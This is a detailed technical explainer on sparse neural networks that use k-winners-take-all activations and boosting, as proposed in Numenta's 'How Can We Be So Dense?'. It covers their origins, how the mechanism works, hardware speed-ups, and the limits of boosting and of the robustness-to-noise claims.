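# Sparse neural networks with k-winners-take-all activations and boosting: how they work and how well they resist noise

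## What are these networks, and what problem were they meant to solve?

Sparse neural networks with k-winners-take-all activations are artificial neural networks in which most of the possible connections between units are missing. In each layer, only a fixed number k of units, those that respond most strongly to the current input, pass on a signal. A rule called boosting gives preference to units that have rarely been in the top k. *How Can We Be So Dense?* (Ahmad and Scheinkman, 2019) proposed this combination to make networks less sensitive to noise. Ahmad and Scheinkman both worked at Numenta, a company that models its algorithms on the brain's neocortex.

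A network can recognise nearly every clean image in a test set and still misclassify many of them once a fraction of the pixels has changed, and its accuracy on the clean images is a poor predictor of this. Ahmad and Scheinkman claimed that their sparse networks are much more resistant to such noise than ordinary networks, with little or no loss of accuracy on clean data.

### Units, layers and training

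A unit is one artificial neuron. It takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant of its own, the bias. The result is the unit's pre-activation. A layer is a group of units that work side by side on the output of the layer before. If x is the list of numbers coming in, W the table of weights (one row per unit) and u the list of biases, then the pre-activations of the whole layer are

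ŷ = W·x + u

and the layer's output is y = f(ŷ), where f is the activation function. Without f there would be no point in stacking layers, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. The usual choice for f is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which lets positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. ReLU already silences some units, but how many depends on the input. A k-winners layer puts a moving threshold in place of the zero, so that k units get through every time.

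Training means finding good weights. In gradient descent, the network processes examples with known answers, and a loss function measures how wrong its outputs are. Backpropagation then calculates which direction to change each weight to lower the loss. Each weight moves a small step in that direction, and the cycle repeats many thousands of times. A unit that outputs zero for an input gets no correction from that input, so a unit that is never among the k winners does not learn.

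An ordinary, or dense, network uses all its weights and has no limit on how many units can be active. Engineers often train dense networks with dropout, which turns off a random share of the units, usually half, for each training example. Dropout only superficially resembles Ahmad and Scheinkman's Numenta design, because it picks units regardless of their response to the input and stops when training ends. The Numenta networks leave out some weights permanently and still limit the number of active units after training, though the limit is somewhat looser than during training.

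### Few weights, few active units, few active moments

"Sparse" has three meanings here, one of which concerns connections. A layer's weight density is the share of its possible connections that may be non-zero, and it does not depend on how active the units are at a given moment.

The other two kinds of sparsity concern activity. Population sparsity means that each input activates few units, while lifetime sparsity means that each unit responds to few inputs. A k-winners layer sets population sparsity directly. Its activation density, the share of units active for one input, is k/n, where n is the number of units. In Ahmad and Scheinkman's network for spoken words, the last hidden layer (the last before the output) has 1,000 units, of which up to 100 can be active for any input. Its activation density is therefore 10%, while its weight density is 40%. Their tables list k/n under the heading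 "sparsity", so a lower figure there means a sparser layer.

Sparse columns do not guarantee sparse rows. If the same ten units win for every input in a layer of 100 units with k = 10, each column is 90% zeros, as intended, but ten rows are completely full and ninety are empty. In a layer without a fixed k, the rows can be sparse when the columns are not. If all 100 units respond only to the same tenth of the inputs, every row is 90% zeros, but each column is either full or empty.

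Neuroscientists measure both properties with one formula, which *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* takes over from earlier work by Vinje and Gallant:

S = (1 − (Σrᵢ/n)² / (Σrᵢ²/n)) / (1 − 1/n)

For population sparseness, rᵢ is the response of unit i to one fixed input and n is the number of units. For lifetime sparseness, rᵢ is the response of one fixed unit to input i and n is the number of inputs. S ranges from 0, when all responses are equal, to 1, when only one is nonzero. If the ten permanent winners in the example all respond with equal strength, population sparseness is 0.9/0.99, or about 0.91, for every input, and the lifetime sparseness of each winner is 0.

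Machine learning researchers also had to distinguish between how many units respond to each input and how many inputs each unit responds to. Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, objected to earlier training methods that penalised units for being active too often across the training set, because such a penalty does not ensure that each input has a sparse representation. They instead fixed the number of units active for each input. In *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders* (2014), they also controlled how often each filter (a small detector that the network slides across an image) is active. They took each filter's strongest response to each of the 100 images in a training batch, kept the largest few per cent of these responses and set the rest to zero. Every filter therefore responds to at least one image in every batch and keeps learning.

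In the Numenta design, each input produces exactly k winners among the n units, so the average unit wins for a fraction k/n of the inputs. Boosting can't change that average, only how evenly the wins are spread across the units.

### Noise and attack

Networks face two quite different kinds of disturbance, and resistance to one is poor evidence of resistance to the other.

Ahmad and Scheinkman tested the networks with random noise, which is generated independently of the network being tested. For MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, they picked a share of the pixels at random and set them to a value near white. For Speech Commands, a collection of one-second recordings of spoken words, they blended white noise into the sound. In both cases the share of noise ranged from zero to one half. These tests measure how often, on average, a network still gives the right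 answer under random noise.

An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input chosen to fool the network, often too small for a person to notice. Robustness to these perturbations depends on whether any change within a given size limit causes a wrong answer, not on the average effect of such changes. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) therefore bases its theory on bounds for worst-case changes.

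An attacker can affect a unit much more than random noise of the same size does. Suppose a unit with weights w reads all 784 pixels of an MNIST image, and someone adds a disturbance of length ε to the image. A disturbance in a random direction typically moves the pre-activation by about ε‖w‖/√784, or ε‖w‖/28, while one along w moves it by the full ε‖w‖, which is 28 times as much. This ratio grows with the number of inputs, so a network can do well under heavy noise and still fail under a light attack. Researchers therefore often test sparse networks separately for each, as Timpl, Entezari and colleagues did with corrupted data and adversarial examples in *Understanding the effect of sparsity on neural networks robustness*.

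Ahmad and Scheinkman's claim is about random noise. They cite adversarial examples in their introduction as a sign that networks are fragile, and they mention a theoretical result on sparsity and adversarial attacks, but they did not test their own networks against such attacks.

### Where the design came from

The oldest predecessor of these networks is sparse distributed memory, a mathematical model of human long-term memory that Pentti Kanerva, then at NASA's Ames Research Center, published in 1988. Kanerva (1992) explains in *Sparse Distributed Memory and Related Models* that the model relies on a property of long vectors. In a space of hundreds of dimensions, any point is relatively far from most of the others, so a stored pattern can suffer a lot of damage before anyone could confuse it with another.

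Kanerva's memory system works with words of, say, 1,000 bits. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible addresses, too many for any machine to give each a storage location, so he scattered about a million locations at random among them. The system stores a word at a given address by writing it into every location whose address differs from that one by no more than a set number of bits. To read, it adds up the contents of all locations near the cue and takes a majority vote on each bit. In one demonstration, Kanerva stored nine noisy copies of a 256-bit picture of a circle and used a tenth noisy copy as the cue. The first reading gave a fairly clean circle, and a second reading, using that circle as the cue, gave a nearly perfect one.

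"Sparse" in Kanerva's title means that the memory has few storage locations relative to its enormous address space. The stored words are not sparse, since about half their bits are ones. But the memory does resemble a k-winners layer in that any one address activates only a small fraction of the locations.

*On the K-Winners-Take-All Network* (Majani, Erlanson and Abu-Mostafa, 1988) analyses a network that does not learn and only finds the K largest of N numbers. Each node starts at one of the numbers and pushes all the other nodes down, while a constant input of 2K − N to each node sets how many can stay positive. With starting values of 0.3, −0.4, 0.7 and 0.1 and K = 2, the network settles with the first and third nodes positive and the other two negative. The paper proves that this always works if the nodes respond steeply enough, because the order of the nodes never changes as the network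 settles.

Makhzani and Frey put the selection inside a network that learns. Their k-sparse autoencoder has one hidden layer and is trained to reproduce its input. It computes the pre-activations of the hidden units, keeps the k largest, sets the others to zero and rebuilds the input from what remains. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the reconstruction error, passing the error back only through the k winners. The selection is the network's only nonlinear step. The learnt features gave better classification on MNIST and on a set of photographs of toys than several rival methods, including dropout. Makhzani and Frey also argued that small amounts of noise should leave the sparse features roughly unchanged if the units' weight vectors differ enough from one another.

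Makhzani and Frey also found the problem that boosting is meant to fix. When k is small, such as 15 on MNIST, a few units can start winning for groups of training images early on and keep winning, while the other units stop learning and become what Makhzani and Frey called "dead". To address this, they started with k = 100, so that every unit got some training, and lowered k to 15 over the first half of the run.

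Numenta came to winner selection from neuroscience, through hierarchical temporal memory (HTM), its theory and software modelling how the neocortex learns sequences. One component, the spatial pooler, converts each binary input into a binary output with a small, nearly constant share of ones, typically 2% in *The HTM Spatial Pooler* (Cui, Ahmad and Hawkins, 2017). It learns by a Hebbian rule, without gradient descent or an error signal. When a unit wins, its connections from active inputs grow stronger and those from inactive inputs grow weaker. The spatial pooler already had boosting, which Cui and colleagues modelled on how real neurons regulate their own excitability.

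Cui and colleagues listed robustness to noise among the properties a spatial pooler should have, and measured it by corrupting an input and counting how many of the winners stayed the same. The 2019 paper instead counts how many of the network's final answers are correct. These measures can disagree, because later layers may compensate for a change in winners or turn a small change into a wrong answer.

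Ahmad and Scheinkman brought these lines together. They describe their layer as a version of the spatial pooler for use in networks trained by backpropagation. It has real-valued outputs instead of ones and zeros, takes its threshold from Makhzani and Frey, keeps boosting from HTM and adds sparse weights, with most connections absent from the start. Later in 2019, a second version of *How Can We Be So Dense?* appeared at a workshop on uncertainty and robustness at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences. The subtitle had changed from *The Benefits of Using Highly Sparse Representations* to *The Robustness of Highly Sparse Representations*. This version added tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and its abstract explicitly mentioned robustness "to random noise".

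### What there is to find out

Sparse representations should resist noise as long as they have enough dimensions, which in a network means enough units. Ahmad and Scheinkman supported this claim with a counting argument about random vectors and with experiments.

It is still unclear whether the robustness is real and whether this design produces it. The networks differ from dense ones in several ways at once, so a better score under noise isn't enough to tell which difference is responsible. In a thread on Numenta's forum about the paper *How Can We Be So Dense?*, one commenter attributes the robustness to sparse weights combined with boosted k-winners, and says sparse weights alone would not be enough. This claim is testable, and it could be wrong even if every number in the paper is right.

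Boosting may also change what individual units respond to. Researchers who want to understand how networks work prefer monosemantic units, which respond to one recognisable feature, to polysemantic ones, which respond to several unrelated features. Selecting winners seems to help. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), which revived the k-sparse autoencoder, reports that units become more monosemantic when only the k largest values are kept. Boosting may have the opposite effect. If every unit is meant to win for 10% of the inputs, a unit that responds only to a feature found in 1% of them falls far short, and boosting will keep raising its chances until it also starts to win for inputs without that feature.

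## How does a k-winners layer with sparse weights work?

Boosting aside, turning an ordinary layer into a Numenta layer takes two changes: sparse weights, and a selection of winners in place of ReLU.

### Connections that never exist

Before training, each unit connects to a random sample of the units in the layer below. Ahmad and Scheinkman fix the weights of all other connections at zero permanently. In their speech network, the last hidden layer has 1,000 units, 1,600 inputs and a weight density of 40%. According to Numenta's *Source code for nupic.torch.modules.sparse_weights* (2019), part of its add-on library for PyTorch, every unit in a layer has the same number of connections. Each unit therefore connects to 640 inputs, and any two units share 256 of them on average.

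Kaiming initialisation, a standard method that gives smaller weights to units with more inputs, sets the starting values of the remaining weights. A sum of many random products varies more than a sum of few, so without this correction signals would grow or shrink from layer to layer. Numenta's library includes a version that counts only a unit's actual connections. If a unit has m connections, each weight starts at a random value between −1/√m and 1/√m. For m = 640, the limits are ±0.040. Counting all 1,600 inputs would give ±0.025, making the initial weighted sums more than a third smaller than in a dense layer.

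The missing weights have to be reset to zero during training because PyTorch stores the full table of weights, including the zeros, and gradient descent can change any entry. Numenta's code keeps a second table, the mask, that marks the missing connections, and provides a function that sets their weights back to zero. The documentation recommends calling this function after each epoch (one full pass through the training data). Within an epoch, the missing weights can drift away from zero and affect the output, so the layer is strictly sparse only right after each reset.

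### Picking the winners

The layer computes its pre-activations in the usual way, leaves the k largest unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Take a layer of six units with k = 2:

| Unit | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Output with ReLU | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Output with k = 2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

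The k-winners layer passes a unit only if its pre-activation is at least the k-th largest, here 0.9, so the threshold changes with the input. If a change in the input adds 0.3 to all six pre-activations, ReLU passes all six units, while the k-winners layer still passes only A and B, now at 1.3 and 1.2.

The moving threshold also makes the output jump. Suppose C rises from 0.8 to 0.91. With ReLU, only C's output changes, by 0.11. With k = 2, C overtakes B, so C's output goes from 0 to 0.91 and B's falls from 0.9 to 0, although B's pre-activation hasn't changed. A small disturbance can therefore change the output a lot if the pre-activations near the threshold are close together. If they are far apart, the same units still win.

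A layer can select winners without this jump. Rafati and Noelle (2019), in *Learning sparse representations in reinforcement learning*, subtract a threshold from all units instead of zeroing the losers. The threshold lies between the k-th largest value and the next largest, a quarter of the way down from the k-th in their example setting. For the six units above it would be 0.875, which leaves A at 0.125, B at 0.025 and C at −0.075. When B and C swap places, both pass through zero, so neither output jumps, but a winner's output no longer equals its pre-activation.

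In the Numenta layer, a winner can be negative. If only one of the six units had a positive pre-activation, the layer would still pass two values, and the second would be zero or less. Numenta's *Source code for nupic.torch.modules.k_winners* (2019) includes an option, off by default, to apply ReLU before the selection, which may leave fewer than k units active. The code does not count a negative winner as active when it updates the duty cycles. By default, the code uses a faster selection method that can pass more than k units when several tie at the threshold value.

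### Learning through the selection

Training uses the gradient of each output, which is the rate at which the output changes with its pre-activation. The gradient is 1 for a winner, whose output equals its pre-activation, and 0 for a loser, whose output stays at zero. ReLU has the same two gradients, but the k-winners layer assigns them by the pre-activation's rank instead of its sign. The gradient doesn't include the jump in output that occurs when a loser replaces a winner, because it describes only changes too small to alter the set of winners.

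The gradient rule confused two readers in the forum thread on Ahmad and Scheinkman's paper. One suspected that the code overrode the true gradients and that the resulting noise in training, rather than sparsity, made the networks robust. The other reported that when he overrode the gradients in his own version, as he thought the paper did, accuracy fell from 94% to 77% at best. Ahmad replied that the second reader had misread the method and that the gradient is 1 for winners and 0 for the rest. The first reader rechecked the code and withdrew the objection.

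A weight changes only if the unit it leads to has won and the input it comes from is non-zero. In the last hidden layer of the speech network, 100 units win during training and 200 of the 1,600 inputs are non-zero. Each winner is connected to about 80 of those 200 inputs, so one training example changes about 8,000 of the layer's 640,000 weights, or 1.25%.

### Layers that scan an image

Both of Ahmad and Scheinkman's test networks begin with convolutional layers, which slide filters across an image and record one response per position. For the speech network, the software first turns each recording into an image called a spectrogram, which shows which frequencies sound at each moment. The speech network's first layer has 64 filters of 5 × 5 points, and each produces a 28 × 28 grid of responses. Max-pooling then keeps only the largest response in each 2 × 2 block, reducing the grid to 14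 × 14.

Ahmad and Scheinkman apply the k-winners step to the pooled responses, where an ordinary network would apply ReLU. The 64 filters produce 12,544 responses, and the step keeps 9.5% of them, about 1,190. By default, Numenta's code picks the winners from all filters and positions together, so most can come from a busy part of the picture and none from a blank part. The code can instead pick winners from among the filters at each position separately.

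A filter uses the same weights at every position, so the software keeps one duty cycle per filter and pools the wins from all positions.

The filters have all their weights. Ahmad and Scheinkman tried sparse filters, found no effect on the results, and suspected that the filters were too small for sparsity to matter, since a filter in the first layer has only 25 weights. But the ready-made models that Numenta (2019) published with the library have sparse filters, with 80% of the weights missing in the second layer of the speech model.

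That speech model also selects its winners before max-pooling, so the 9.5% refers to the responses before pooling, where the layer picks about 4,770 winners from 50,176. If the winners all fall in different pooling blocks, they all survive, so up to 38% of the values that reach the next layer can be non-zero. Anyone who repeats the experiments with the published models is therefore testing a somewhat different design from the one in the paper.

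### A larger k after training

After training, Ahmad and Scheinkman raise k by 50%. In the six-unit example, k goes from 2 to 3, so C also keeps its value of 0.8. They report that the increase slightly improved accuracy but do not explain why.

The paper's tables list the activation densities used in training, but the networks were less sparse than that when tested for noise. The last hidden layer of the speech network has 100 winners in training and 150 in use, or 15% of its units. The hidden layer of the smallest MNIST network has 150 units, with 50 winners in training and 75 in use, or half the layer. A ReLU layer with random starting weights also has about half its units active, though training can change that share a good deal.

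The increase may not matter much, since Numenta's ready-made models leave k unchanged by default.

### Dropout, DropConnect and pruning

Dropout is a well-known method that sets a new random selection of a network's units to zero in each round of training. DropConnect, also well known, does the same to weights.

On the forum, a reader asked Ahmad and Scheinkman how their random missing weights differed from DropConnect. One reply pointed out that a DropConnect network uses all its weights after training, so it is still a dense model. Methods like DropConnect are often understood as training many smaller networks that share weights and then using them all together. With a fixed mask, the network uses the same set of connections throughout training.

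Pruning also produces a network with permanently missing weights. Engineers usually train a dense network, remove the weights that matter least and then train the remaining ones further. They can therefore choose which weights to remove based on training, whereas Numenta's mask is random and fixed before the network has seen any data. If the mask leaves out a useful connection, training can't restore it, and the layer has to rely on other units that happen to receive the same input. However, a fixed mask removes the need to train a dense network first. Pruning by itself doesn't limit how many units are active. Ahmad and Scheinkman consider it complementary to their method and suggest that the two could be combined.

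### How much work sparsity could save

A multiplication contributes to a weighted sum only if both the input and the weight are non-zero. The fraction of multiplications that contribute is therefore the fraction of non-zero activations in the layer below times the fraction of non-zero weights in the layer itself. If both are 10%, 1% of the multiplications contribute.

Selecting winners saves no work in the layer where it happens, because the network has to compute all the pre-activations before it can rank them. The benefit comes in the next layer, which receives mostly zeros. Ranking takes little computation by comparison. Rafati and Noelle estimate that it takes on the order of n + k log k steps for n units and k winners, or fewer than 2,000 steps for 1,000 units and 100 winners.

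In the speech network, the second convolutional layer would need 10.24 million multiplications if it were fully dense. Its filters have all their weights, but only 9.5% of its inputs are active, so the saving is about 10.5-fold. The last hidden layer would need 1.6 million multiplications if dense, but with 12.5% of its inputs active and 40% of its weights present, it needs only 80,000, a 20-fold saving. These ratios match those in Ahmad and Scheinkman, but they apply to the k used in training. Raising k by half activates 300 inputs instead of 200 in the last hidden layer and reduces its saving to about 13-fold.

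Ahmad and Scheinkman also give a 35-fold saving for a sparser version of the network, with 1,500 hidden units and a weight density of 10%. That figure is probably too low, because their formula includes the number of units in the layer one extra time. This doesn't affect the ratio when both networks have 1,000 units, but it does when one has 1,500. Counting the multiplications directly gives 30,000 against 1.6 million, a saving of about 53-fold.

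Ahmad and Scheinkman report that their 2019 sparse networks ran at the same speed as the dense ones, because PyTorch and TensorFlow, the main frameworks at the time, could not make proper use of the zeros.

### Getting the speed out of a chip

Hunter, Spracklen and Ahmad (2021), in *Two Sparsities Are Better Than One*, explain why zeros are hard to skip. Processors are fastest when they work through long, regular blocks of numbers. A program that stores only the non-zero weights also has to store each one's position, look it up and fetch the matching input from elsewhere in memory. Sparse activations are even harder to handle because the winners change with every input, so the program can't determine their positions in advance.

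Hunter and colleagues measured how much sparsity speeds up the multiplication of two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices with Intel's mathematics library. When one matrix was 96% zeros, the speed-up was about twofold, compared with a theoretical 25-fold. There was no speed-up when both matrices were 96% zeros, although the theoretical figure is 625-fold. At lower sparsity, the library's sparse routines were slower than ordinary dense multiplication.

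Their solution, Complementary Sparsity, packs several sparse sets of weights into one dense set. If each filter has 80% of its weights missing, five filters fit into the space of one, provided that no two of them have a weight in the same place. The chip then works as follows:

1. It finds the winners of the layer below and their positions.
2. For each winner, it fetches all the packed weights stored at that position and multiplies them by the winner's value.
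3. Each weight carries a tag that identifies its filter, and the chip uses the tag to send the product to the right sum.

The mask can no longer be completely random, since filters packed together must not overlap. Hunter and colleagues report no loss of accuracy from this restriction. To pick winners quickly after the fully connected layer, the chip counts how many units have each of the 256 possible values, then adds up the counts, starting with the highest value, until it reaches k. After convolutional layers, it picks winners separately at each position.

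Tests of the method used a version of the speech network with 1,500 hidden units. The dense version had 2,522,128 weights. The sparse one had 127,696, about a twentieth as many, with 10% to 12% of its units active. Both were between 96.4% and 96.9% accurate. Each network ran on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits, first as a single copy and then with as many copies as would fit.

| Version | Words per second, one copy | Speed-up | Copies on the full chip | Words per second, full chip | Speed-up |
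|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 3,049 | 1 | 4 | 12,195 | 1 |
| Sparse weights only | 35,714 | 11.7 | 24 | 689,655 | 56.5 |
| Sparse weights and activations | 102,564 | 33.6 | 20 | 1,369,863 | 112.3 |

Hunter and colleagues estimate that energy efficiency improved about as much as full-chip speed. They also ran the sparse network on a much smaller chip, too small for the dense one, and it was still about 15 times as fast as a single dense copy on the large chip.

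The 112-fold figure should be treated with some caution, because Hunter and colleagues implemented the dense and sparse networks differently. For the dense network, they used the chip maker's standard software, which breaks a network down into calls to ready-made processing blocks. For the sparse networks, they designed circuits specifically for this task. They point out that the ready-made blocks are hand-optimised and their own circuits are not, so their results could still improve. But a circuit built for a single network also has an advantage over general-purpose blocks. The version with sparse weights alone has a twentieth of the weights, so skipping multiplications should make it at most 20 times as fast. The full chip ran it 56.5 times as fast, so something else must have contributed.

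The comparison between the two sparse versions is more direct because both were built with the same tools. Using the sparse activations from k-winners selection increased speed by a further factor of two to three, well short of the eight- to tenfold saving that activation densities of 10% to 12% would allow in theory. Part of the shortfall arose because the first layer always receives a dense input and became a bottleneck once the other layers were faster. The circuits that handle the winners' positions also take up space, so only 20 copies fit on the chip instead of 24.

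The gains were much smaller on an ordinary processor. Hunter and colleagues ran the network with sparse weights on a 24-core Intel chip using four common software packages. Two ran it no faster than the dense network, one ran it twice as fast, and one ran it three times as fast. None could also use sparse activations.

Numenta later turned to language models on ordinary processors. In January 2023, it claimed that its version of BERT, a language model developed by Google, processed 62 times as much text on Intel's new server chips as standard BERT did on the previous generation. Much of that gain came from the new chips. For a similar result with BERT-Large, the bigger version of the model, Intel (2023) attributed a factor of 6.5 to the chips and a further factor of 9 to Numenta. Intel also advertised a 70-fold gain over an AMD chip, but ServeTheHome, a site that covers server hardware, would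 have preferred a comparison with AMD's newer models. The figures are the companies' own, and they do not separate the effect of sparse activations from that of sparse weights, so the FPGA experiment is a better guide to what selecting winners can save.

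## How does boosting keep all units in use?

Without boosting, a k-winners layer tends to rely on a few of its units. Random starting weights make some units respond strongly to many inputs, so these units win more often. Training updates only the winners, fitting them to the data and leaving the rest unchanged. According to Ahmad and Scheinkman, a small number of units can dominate at first and then, through learning, become active for a large percentage of inputs.

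The spatial pooler has the same problem, although it learns by a Hebbian rule. In the Numenta forum thread *Understanding Boosting in Spatial Pooler*, Lamb asked how to stop boosting from constantly changing the winners for a given input. A researcher who was studying boosting at the time replied, and also explained why some units win so often. A unit that wins tends to connect to more input bits that are correlated with the ones it already reads, so it wins for more inputs. His preliminary results suggested that boosting may be needed when the data contain many different inputs with correlated parts. With random, independent inputs, the wins spread out without boosting. Images and speech have correlated parts, since neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, as do neighbouring moments of sound.

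In another thread on the forum, *Deep neural networks need boosting*, a user trained an autoencoder to reproduce 16 × 16 images of Unicode characters. It had 1,000 hidden units, 2% of them active at a time, and no boosting. The same units were active nearly all the time. The user then noticed that the network had been training against random numbers, but many units still never became active after he fixed this.

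Units that never win greatly reduce the number of patterns a layer can represent. A layer of 1,000 units with k = 100 has about 10¹⁴⁰ possible sets of winners, but only about 10⁵⁹ if just 200 of the units ever win. Ahmad and Scheinkman want all units to be equally active because their theory of noise resistance assumes that patterns are spread evenly over the possible sets.

### Counting the wins

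Boosting needs a record of how often each unit has won recently. This record is the unit's duty cycle d, which changes after every input:

d ← (1 − α)·d + α·[won]

The term [won] is 1 if the unit was among the k winners and 0 otherwise. The constant α, a small number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old results lose influence. With α = 0.01, a unit with a duty cycle of 0.200 moves to 0.208 after a win and to 0.198 after a loss. Each input's influence halves every 69 inputs.

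If a unit keeps winning for the same share of inputs, its duty cycle settles near that share and fluctuates around it. A smaller α reduces the fluctuations but makes the duty cycle slower to follow a real change in the share.

### From duty cycle to boost

The layer compares each duty cycle with the target duty cycle k/n, the value all units would have if they won equally often. From the difference it calculates a boost:

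b = exp(β(k/n − d))

A unit exactly on target has a boost of 1. The boost is higher for units that win too rarely and lower for units that win too often. The boost strength β sets how steeply the boost changes with the duty cycle, and β = 0 turns boosting off. Ahmad and Scheinkman used a β of 1.0 or 1.5 in all their sparse networks.

The layer multiplies every pre-activation by the unit's boost and picks the k largest results. It then passes on the winners' original pre-activations, without the boost. In the six-unit layer with k = 2, the target duty cycle is 2/6, or about 0.33. Suppose that A and B have won most of the time so far, and that β = 1.5:

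| Unit | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Duty cycle | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Boost | 0.497 | 0.577 | 1.221 | 1.419 | 1.419 | 1.419 |
| Boosted value | 0.497 | 0.519 | 0.977 | 0.426 | 0.142 | −0.284 |
| Output | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Boosting changes the winners from A and B to B and C, so A outputs zero even though it responds most strongly to the input. C outputs its pre-activation, 0.8, because the boosted value, 0.977, is used only to select the winners.

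Which units win depends on β. At β = 1, A narrowly beats B, so A and C win. At β = 2, C and D win, although D's pre-activation is less than a third of A's.

With α = 0.01, A's duty cycle falls from 0.8 to 0.792 after this loss, while B's rises from 0.7 to 0.703. If the network kept receiving the same input, A would overtake B on the fourth showing. The set of winners for a given input can therefore change over time even when the weights stay the same.

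The documentation for Numenta's TensorFlow version, *nupic.tensorflow.layers*, confirms that the layer does not output the boosted values. If it did, a winner's output would vary with its duty cycle, and the next layer would have to keep adjusting to changes unrelated to the input.

Boosting gives a rarely active unit the chance to learn, but whether learning strengthens the unit's response depends on the learning rule. In the spatial pooler, a win makes the unit respond more strongly the next time. Gradient descent weakens the unit's response if that would reduce the network's error, and the unit then needs the boost again to win.

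### How far a boost can reach

The formula limits how much boosting can do. Ahmad and Scheinkman do not discuss this limit, but a little arithmetic gives it. For two units i and j, the ratio of their boosts is

bᵢ/bⱼ = exp(β(dⱼ − dᵢ))

The target k/n doesn't affect which units win, because it scales all the boosts in a layer by the same factor. It sets the duty cycle at which the boost is exactly 1.

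Duty cycles lie between 0 and 1, so boost factors differ most between a unit that never wins and one that always wins. The ratio of their boost factors is e^β, or about 2.7 for β = 1 and 4.5 for β = 1.5. The unit that never wins can displace the other only if its pre-activation is at least 37% of the other's at β = 1, or 22% at β = 1.5. If its pre-activation never reaches that level, it stays idle however long training lasts.

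Even when boosting lets a weaker unit win sometimes, the stronger unit still wins more often. Suppose two units compete for one place, and one always has twice the pre-activation of the other. Without boosting, the stronger unit wins every time. With boosting, its duty cycle falls until the two boosted values are equal, which happens when the duty cycles differ by ln 2/β. The stronger unit then wins about 85% of the time at β = 1 and about 73% at β = 1.5. Some imbalance has to remain, because units with equal duty cycles get equal boosts, and the stronger unit would win every time again.

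In Cui and colleagues, the spatial pooler uses a β of 100 with an activation density of 2%. Part of the difference from the 2019 networks comes from the lower density, since a unit with a target of 2% can fall short of it by at most 0.02. But the spatial pooler's boosting is still far stronger. The table compares it with a k-winners layer that has an activation density of 10%, like the last hidden layer of the speech network:

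| How often the unit wins | Boost, k-winners layer, β = 1 | Boost, k-winners layer, β = 1.5 | Boost, spatial pooler, β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.11 | 1.16 | 7.4 |
| On target | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Twice the target | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Five times the target | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.0003 |
| Always | 0.41 | 0.26 | practically 0 |

In the k-winners layer, boosting mainly holds back units that win far too often. It does little to help an idle unit compete with one that wins at the target rate. Even at β = 1.5, the idle unit needs 86% of the other unit's pre-activation to win. In the spatial pooler, an idle unit needs only 14%.

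Strong boosting also amplifies chance fluctuations in duty cycles. If a spatial pooler unit wins for 2% of inputs at random, and its duty cycle covers about the last 1,000 inputs, chance alone typically shifts its boost by a third or more. In the speech network's hidden layer at β = 1.5, the same averaging would leave a shift of about 1%. Using the spatial pooler's β in the speech network would therefore make the winners depend much more on chance and less on the input.

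The spatial pooler's exponential formula replaced an older rule whose boosts never fell below 1, a change Yuwei announced in *Introduce new spatial pooler boosting rule (breaking change)*. The old rule could only help weak units, while the new one also holds strong units back. The old rule's sudden steps also often made the system unstable. Cui and colleagues say that the exact formula is not critical and that they chose the exponential one for its simplicity.

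### Why a boost can't rescue a negative unit

Multiplying by a boost above 1 raises a positive pre-activation but lowers a negative one. In the six-unit example, F has a pre-activation of −0.2 and a boost of 1.419. The result is −0.284, so the boost moves F further from winning, although it is supposed to help.

If a unit's pre-activation is negative for every training input, boosting can't make the unit win as long as k other units have positive pre-activations. Its weights therefore get no gradient, and it can recover only if training changes the layer below so that its pre-activation becomes positive.

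When fewer than k units are positive, some negative units have to win, and boosting then favors the overused ones. Suppose two units both have a pre-activation of −0.2, one with A's duty cycle of 0.8 and the other with F's of 0.1. Boosting multiplies the overused unit's value by 0.497, which raises it to −0.099, and lowers the neglected unit's to −0.284, so the overused unit ranks higher. This is unlikely in a layer with a 10% activation density, which usually has enough positive units. The risk is greater in the smallest MNIST network, which keeps half its hidden units active after training.

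Numenta's PyTorch code does not solve this problem. Its k-winners module passes the pre-activations to the selection step without first shifting them above zero. The optional ReLU sets negative values to zero, but multiplying zero by any boost still gives zero. The module also does not count wins with negative values in the duty cycles, so a unit with only such wins is treated as if it had never won and keeps the highest possible boost.

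Batch normalisation can help keep units in use if it is applied before the winners are selected. It shifts and rescales each unit's values so that they average zero over a batch of training examples. At least at the start of training, each unit is then positive for some inputs. Ahmad and Scheinkman used batch normalisation in every layer of their speech networks, but found that it did not help on MNIST.

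In the spatial pooler, a unit's score is the number of active inputs it is connected to, so it can't be negative. But a unit with no connections to active inputs scores zero, and boosting can't change that. Lamb describes a second mechanism that helps such units, which forum members call bumping. If a unit's connections rarely match any input, the spatial pooler strengthens them directly, whether or not the unit wins. The k-winners layer inherits boosting from the spatial pooler, but not bumping.

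### Measuring how evenly the wins are spread

Cui and colleagues measure the spread of wins with layer entropy. For a unit that wins for a fraction d of the inputs, the entropy in bits is

H(d) = −d·log₂ d − (1 − d)·log₂(1 − d)

The layer entropy is the average of H over all units. A unit that never wins or always wins contributes zero, because its activity carries no information about the input. Since k fixes the average duty cycle, layer entropy is highest when all units win equally often. In the six-unit example, it is 0.62 bits per unit, out of a maximum of 0.92.

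Cui and colleagues trained a spatial pooler with 1,024 units on 100 random patterns. Before training, about 30% of the units did not win for any pattern, while a few won much more often than the rest. After training, almost every unit won for about 2% of the patterns. Layer entropy rose from 0.1221 to 0.1320 bits per unit, or 91% to 98% of the maximum of 0.1345. Cui and colleagues credit boosting with the increase. But these figures only compare the spatial pooler before and after training, and the Hebbian rule was also changing the connections during training, so they don't isolate the effect of boosting.

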